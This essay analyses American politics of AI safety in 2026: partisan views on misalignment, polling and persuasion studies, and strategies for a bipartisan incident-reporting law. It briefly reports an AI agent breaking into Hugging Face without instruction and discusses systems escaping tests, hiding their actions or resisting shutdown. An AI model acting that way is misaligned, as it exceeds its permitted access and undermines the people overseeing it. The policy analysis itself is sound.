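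The order is mostly about misuse. Trump told federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). National security officials would also develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

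A remedy for misuse went ahead and nothing comparable did for misalignment, as the view predicts. But the rejected draft was also about cyberattacks. Industry and some officials objected to a remedy for misuse when it placed a burden on AI companies, and they dropped their opposition, or at least lost the argument, when the burden shrank. The burden therefore seems to have mattered more than which danger the order was meant to reduce. Objecting to the 90-day requirement also doesn't seem to have led anyone involved to deny that AI-assisted hacking was a danger, since Trump signed an order against it twelve days later.

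A test of hacking ability is also useful against misalignment, because a model that can break into a network for a criminal can also do it with no criminal directing it, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials use the tests for that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

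Trump dismissed the AI executives' call for a slowdown that month, but about two weeks later his administration announced an order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials were evidently willing to make policy on superintelligence when the remedy was cooperation. They may not have accepted that people might lose control of it, because a government that only wanted to build superintelligence first could also issue such an order.

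### Voters and strict rules

Solution aversion can explain why many voters doubt that misalignment is a danger only if those voters dislike the remedies, and most voters don't seem to. A 2025 Gallup poll, cited by Built In, found that 80% of US adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of fast innovation. In other polls, majorities of both parties want AI strictly regulated.

These questions may be too easy, since they don't mention China. Scott Rasmussen's survey of 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March 2026 asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Napolitan News Service reported in *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) that 43% considered limited regulation the bigger risk, 33% considered strict rules the bigger risk, and 23% weren't sure.

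Republicans chose limited regulation as the bigger risk slightly more often than Democrats, by 48% to 42%. If about a third of the sample belonged to each party, that 6-point difference has a margin of error of 7 to 8 points, so Republicans may not have been more worried. But if this view explained why the right doubts misalignment more than the left, Republicans should have been much less worried about limited regulation than Democrats, and the survey shows no sign of that. It took place six months before Trump and the AI executives fell out over a slowdown, so Republicans might answer differently now.

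Rasmussen's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much solution aversion could lower belief among the public as a whole. If everyone in the 33% who feared strict rules more reacted to them as strongly as Campbell and Kay's Republicans reacted to a carbon tax, belief would fall by 33 points in that group, or by about 11 points overall. This estimate is generous, because most persuasion effects are small and because it assumes that people think of strict rules whenever they hear about misalignment. In Quinnipiac's forced choice, concern about human users exceeded concern about AI agents by 19 points. The two numbers measure different things, but solution aversion probably explains at most part of the 19-point gap.

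Engagious's focus groups support the same conclusion. Participants backed six specific policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so most had no reason to doubt the danger out of dislike for the remedy. Conservatives did prefer named measures to "more regulation". The phrase seems to bother them more than the policies do, possibly because it reminds them of other government rules they have disliked. Solution aversion among voters may therefore depend on how a speaker describes the remedy, and a warning that avoids the word "regulation" may not trigger it.

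A pause has less support. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction and 44% wanted a pause, so at least 16% saw that chance without endorsing a pause. The same was true of at least 12% of Harris voters. These voters believed in the danger but rejected a pause or weren't sure about one.

Voters' other worries don't depend much on the remedies either. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), voters who have to choose are more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about AI escaping human control. Yet some of the usual remedies for economic disruption, such as taxes on automation, conflict with free-market views at least as much as safety tests do. If people avoided believing in dangers whose remedies they disliked, we would expect them to avoid believing in economic disruption too.

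### Officials and investors

This view is more plausible for people who would have to carry out the remedies or pay for them. A voter who decides that misalignment is real can go on as before. But an official in an administration that has promised to beat China would have to argue for a change of policy, and an investor might have to accept that much of their portfolio is worth less. Sacks has been both an investor and an official in such an administration.

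Trump's statements about AI fit the pattern fairly closely, since he urged caution when nobody was asking him to restrain it and dismissed the danger once the executives proposed a slowdown. But by then he had also invested much political effort in AI, and politicians sometimes deny a danger in public that they take seriously in private. Solution aversion is a change in what someone believes, which can't be established from speeches. Anonymous surveys of officials would be better evidence, especially if researchers randomly varied the remedy they described.

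The view does not easily explain the heads of AI companies. Few people would lose more from a slowdown than Amodei, Altman and Musk, yet they have supported one. A defender of the view could answer that a coordinated slowdown would cost each company much less than stopping alone, and might even be profitable if it led to favourable rules. If so, having money in AI isn't enough to make a person doubt misalignment, because the doubt depends on what the person expects the remedy to cost.

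Solution aversion may still have influenced some voters in the autumn of 2026, when fewer Republicans than in May said that AI was developing too fast. In May that answer didn't imply support for any particular policy, but by late September it sounded like support for a slowdown. Some Republicans may have disliked the slowdown itself, while others may just have followed Trump. He rejected the executives' proposal within days, so the polls can't distinguish between these two explanations.

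## What each view implies for building a coalition on AI safety

The four explanations suggest different strategies for advocates who want left and right to act together on AI. If misalignment is simply hard to imagine, advocates can start with dangers people already picture, or make misalignment easier to picture. If listeners distrust AI executives, advocates need other speakers. If people object because of their worldview or because they dislike the proposed remedy, it may be better to settle on a policy that people with different values can accept for their own reasons. Advocates have tried leading with misuse, starting from jobs and children, warning directly about loss of control, and seeking agreement only on policies.

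The danger a coalition emphasizes can affect what becomes law. For example, mandatory incident reporting would require AI companies to tell a government agency when one of their systems causes serious harm or nearly does, much as airlines must report serious incidents as well as crashes. It would cost companies far less than a pause in AI development, and it could help against both misuse and misalignment. But lawmakers have to define an incident, and they will probably define it to fit the danger they have been hearing about. The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of any definition, because an AI agent did the harm without anyone asking it to.

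### Leading with misuse

More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. Police chiefs and generals can warn about misuse, so the public doesn't have to rely on AI executives for the warning. Congress has also been willing to legislate against a form of misuse. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, the one enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected federal AI bills, deals with the publication of intimate images without consent, including images made with AI.

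Many defences against criminals would also work against a misaligned AI. A power grid that keeps out human hackers is harder for an AI agent to break into. A laboratory supplier that screens orders for dangerous DNA would stop such an order whether it came from a terrorist or an AI agent.

Other misuse policies do nothing about misalignment or make it harder to deal with. Longer sentences for fraud wouldn't deter an AI system with its own aims. A ban on downloadable models would keep them from terrorists, but also from independent researchers who look for misalignment in them. Misuse also may not unite people as reliably as advocates hope. The Seismic Foundation's messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

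Lawmakers who had heard only about misuse might define an incident as a crime committed with an AI system. A company would then have to report a user who got past its safeguards to plan a bombing, but perhaps not the Hugging Face break-in. Drafters could cover cases like the break-in by defining an incident by what the system did, such as entering a computer without permission, whether or not anyone intended it. But industry lobbyists would have an incentive to ask for the narrower definition, and lawmakers who worried only about criminals would see little reason to refuse.

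### Starting from jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians rarely take on a powerful industry unless the public presses them to, and that talk of extinction hasn't produced that pressure. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low worldwide even after prominent scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news coverage of a teenager's suicide after using a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are a rough guide to public interest.

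They hope that action on such cases will lead to wider rules. Outrage over a suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. An agency set up for this work could later deal with catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be treated as one issue, "the environment". But they warn that campaigns could stop at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, or provoke opponents into calling the whole subject a moral panic.

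Recent bills give some support to both the hope and the warning. Mitchell (2026) reported in the *Daily Signal* in April that three Democratic senators were co-sponsoring Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, and that it was expected to clear the Judiciary Committee. This is real bipartisan agreement, but on the kind of measure that Trippenbach and colleagues consider shallow. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office goes further by combining the GUARD Act and other protections for children with a program to evaluate advanced AI systems, so a senator who wanted the child protections would also have to vote for the evaluation program.

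Jobs may be a weaker starting point than the message test suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of political action, because they felt retraining was their own responsibility. Jobs are also one of the subjects on which the parties differ most.

A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and then finds the organisers lobbying about superintelligence may feel that they exploited her concern for her child, and she may distrust the next warning. Advocates can reduce this risk by explaining from the start how the two issues are connected. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself is misaligned in the broad sense, since neither its makers nor his parents wanted that. A campaigner can honestly say that a company unable to foresee what its chatbot will tell a child may also be unable to foresee what its AI agents will do.

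An incident reporting law that came out of this campaign would probably cover chatbots that harm their users. Unlike the misuse version, it would apply to behaviour that nobody intended. But it might cover only products on sale to the public, and so miss an agent that escaped during a company's own testing. Layoffs would hardly fit into such a law, because replacing staff with AI is not an incident.

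### Arguing for loss of control directly

Advocates can avoid suspicion of a bait and switch by saying what worries them most. Lawmakers who accept that people could lose control of AI also have a reason to defend the parts of a bill that address that risk. This approach depends on whether ordinary people find the argument about losing control persuasive.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in all. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate, about 75 (15%) lowered it, and the rest kept it the same. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. The average estimate rose by about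 1.3 percentage points.

The first poll also listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. This suggests that advocates' arguments may be less persuasive once opponents respond.

One of the eleven arguments, included as a decoy, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Surveys that ask people how convincing they find a message may therefore reveal little about whether it changes their minds.

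The argument that experts take the risk seriously was the least effective. A reader of the post suggested that this was because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction. Participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts' figure may have led them to lower theirs. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including people's use of catastrophic tools. These did better than arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents, which fits the view that misuse is easier to imagine. But only about 45 people in the main poll would have read each argument, and AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy".

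Johanna Roniger ran a larger experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article did the most to raise people's sense of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in AI development. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

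All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest with the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Roniger found that people supported regulation more when they thought it would work, and that they considered the frightening article less credible. Advocates might therefore do better to follow a warning with a remedy that sounds effective.

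Her articles described both misuse and misalignment, so it's impossible to tell from the results which danger persuaded people. She also advises caution because she tested many things without firm predictions. In a comment on her post, Roniger adds that Republicans already thought the risk was higher but were less supportive of regulation. They had apparently accepted the danger but not the remedy, which is different from solution aversion.

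The largest changes came from a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on superintelligence. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

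| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they were unlike the general public. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, so half of the audience is missing from the comparison, possibly including those whom Soares annoyed. Some of the rest may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Soares also helped write the study of his talk. The results suggest that interested newcomers can change their minds in an hour, but provide little evidence about people who would never have come.

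Counterarguments reversed the effect in the AI Impacts poll, but estimates still rose at Harvard, where Kestin raised counterarguments. One difference is that Soares could reply to them. Researchers could test whether a reply matters by showing some readers an argument and an objection, and others the same two texts followed by an answer.

Neither AI Impacts nor Kestin and Soares report results by party, so their work can't show whether direct argument narrows or widens the disagreement between left and right. The Engagious focus groups suggest that both sides will listen when the speaker describes a real incident instead of quoting AI executives.

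An incident reporting law based on this argument would cover systems that escape a test environment, hide what they are doing or resist being switched off, even if they harmed nobody. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify. But a law limited to such events would leave out fraud and chatbots that harm children, and so lose the support of the people who care most about those problems.

### The objection that talk of extinction distracts

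Some AI ethics scholars object that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in *Scientific American* in 2023. A *Nature* editorial that year, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that a focus on extinction reflects rich countries' fears, while people in poorer countries already suffer from AI-driven misinformation. The critics also suspect that such warnings serve AI companies' interests.

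If they are right, arguing directly about superintelligence would drive away some of the people on the left who are most likely to join a coalition. It would also undermine the strategy of starting with concerns about jobs and children, because each warning would make people less concerned about chatbots.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, with 1,500 from Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*.

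The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. But present harms still worried people more, even those who had just read about extinction. Participants thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and more likely to do so, and that the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact if they happened.

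One result gives the critics some support. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger June experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The June figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

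This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public care less about present harms. But the objection is also about how legislators, editors and charities spend limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that holds six hearings a year and devotes four to superintelligence has two left for everything else, however worried its voters are about bias. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study how these groups set priorities, and they measured opinions just after a single exposure, whereas the critics complain of years of coverage. They also didn't recruit anyone in the poorer countries the critics have in mind.

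The study's data are public, and one group read only headlines about present harms. Someone could check whether those headlines also raised concern about extinction. If they did, that would help the case for starting a coalition from concerns about jobs and children.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

The fourth strategy is to seek what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, which don't require anyone to win the argument about misalignment. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) uses the idea to explain how judges with incompatible philosophies decide cases together. They agree on an outcome and a narrow reason for it, without settling deeper principles.

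People may want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. People with any of these reasons can vote for the same law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein writes that judges who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. He contrasts this approach with that of the philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in how people who disagree about particular cases might agree on abstract principles.

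Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI. They wanted to reconcile scholars who study AI's present harms with those who worry about its distant future, the same two camps as in the argument about distraction. They think such an agreement makes sense when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. They suggest that the two camps could work together on military AI and disinformation. As a precedent, they cite the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. By agreeing on concrete policy goals, those scientists helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

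A coalition that chooses a remedy first can include people who disagree about the danger. This idea comes from work about scholars, not political parties, but it suits a divided public well. A conservative doesn't have to accept a story that blames admired businessmen, and nobody has to imagine a machine with aims of its own. People who would doubt a danger because they fear its remedy already know what they are being asked to support.

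Several groups could support the same incident reporting law without agreeing about AI.

| Supporter | Reason for wanting reports | Incident the supporter most wants to hear about |
|---|---|---|
| A national security conservative | Rivals may turn American models against the country | Foreign agents use a model to attack a power grid |
| A parent | Companies hide what their products do to children | A chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself |
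| A believer in small government | Courts and customers can punish carelessness if they know about it, without a licensing system | A company's agent destroys a customer's records |
| A researcher who fears misalignment | Small failures may give warning of large ones | A system escapes from a test or hides what it is doing |

Nobody listed in the table would be satisfied with a law that covered only one row, so the coalition has a reason to define incidents broadly. This is the strategy's main advantage over the others, which each tend to produce a law based on a single fear.

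Stix and Maas describe three weaknesses of such an agreement. It is brittle, because nobody knows in advance where it will break. If the first year's reports show agents escaping from tests at several companies, the researcher may want a pause, while the conservative may want the reports kept secret from China, and the agreement doesn't settle which of them should prevail. As a stopgap, it may also cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. Finally, people may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI", and discover later that they meant different things by it. To avoid this, a reporting law would have to specify which events count, how soon a company must report them and who may read the reports.

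### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt at such a coalition is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and control it. A short preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction, and signers could support the statement for whichever of these reasons they chose.

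They were a varied group. O'Brien (2025) reported that evangelical leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had joined Prince Harry and prominent computer scientists. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, also names Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds Mike Mullen, a former national security official, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

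If people trust experts who share their values, as Kahan argues, this is a sensible way to present a warning. Almost any American could find someone they admire on the list, and someone they dislike. No study seems to have measured whether the list changed anyone's mind.

The wording only partly succeeds as an incompletely theorized agreement, because it proposes a concrete ban but leaves the conditions for lifting it vague. Bannon and Bengio could disagree about how many scientists make a "broad consensus", or about whether a vote in Congress counts as public buy-in. These disagreements hardly matter for a petition, but a law would have to define both conditions.

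The institute has published different counts of the statement's signatures: 71,390 on the statement's site and 134,015 on a list of the institute's letters. The United States has not prohibited superintelligence. Bernie Sanders had a bill to prohibit it by September 2026, but there is no evidence that the statement led to the bill.

In March 2026 the institute followed the statement with a broader Pro-Human AI Declaration and a poll of 1,004 likely voters, which it commissioned. According to *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), more than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI systems. The poll asked voters to choose between opposing statements, so the wording of the rejected options may account for some of the support.

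### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

Three weeks before the statement, Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that comes close to mandatory incident reporting. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and assess how likely they are to cause serious incidents, which PYMNTS (2025) reported would include loss of control. According to LegisTrack's summary of the bill, developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

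The senators gave several reasons for the same program. A press release from Senator Hawley's office (2025) mentions national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and the bill's text adds public safety and economic competitiveness. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI welcomed the bill for another reason, as a step towards preventing "catastrophic and existential risks". A trade unionist and a researcher who expects human extinction could therefore both support the bill as written.

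The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and a year later Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote. By then they put more weight on misalignment. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a letter in which they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the damage such agents could do. Real incidents had made it easier for politicians to argue directly about misalignment.

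Other pairs of Republicans and Democrats had their own proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill's drafters would not have to decide whether such an attack was misuse or misalignment, since someone would be liable either way. Senators also proposed disclosure rules for some AI companies, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

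Senators were also negotiating a wider bill that would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Overriding state laws might win over Republicans who want fewer rules, but it could lose supporters who like their states' existing rules.

None of this had led to a vote by mid-September 2026. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November election. Senators in both parties expected no progress either, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Agreement across parties gets a bill introduced, but it doesn't give congressional leaders a reason to spend time on the bill. Trippenbach and colleagues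 could fairly say that this is why a coalition needs public pressure as well as a well-drafted bill.

### If one party adopts the cause

The present overlap between the parties could end if voters came to see AI safety as one party's project. The same week that Hawley and Blumenthal's letter appeared, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. A supporter who accepts the comparison has a reason to treat a warning about AI as an attack on the president. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's calls for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

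Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day, a House Democrat proposed a draft plan to help people sue AI developers and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. Each plan may be sensible, but together they could lead voters to see fear of AI as a Democratic position.

One party's backing can break up the coalition behind a policy without changing total support. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans favour an incident reporting law, and that the parties are the same size. Democratic leaders then make the law a campaign promise, and support rises to 75% among Democrats but falls to 40% among Republicans. Overall support is still 57.5%, but the gap between the parties has grown from 5 points to 35. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a law that most Republican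 voters oppose would probably fail even if most of the country wanted it.

The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines suggest that one measure can become partisan while a very similar one does not. Most people in both parties still want AI to stay under human control, and advocates may be able to protect that agreement by introducing each bill with a sponsor from each party and keeping it out of both parties' campaigns.

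But staying out of party politics also has a drawback, because congressional leaders can easily ignore a bill that neither party campaigns on, as Hawley and Blumenthal found. It would be better if politicians in both parties competed for the credit, which is possible because voters don't yet trust either party much more than the other on AI. The Institute for Family Studies experiment suggests that voters in both parties would reward them for it, at least where children are concerned.

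Hawley may therefore matter more to the coalition than the wording of his bills. If he lost interest and a Democrat reintroduced the same text, many Republicans might oppose it.
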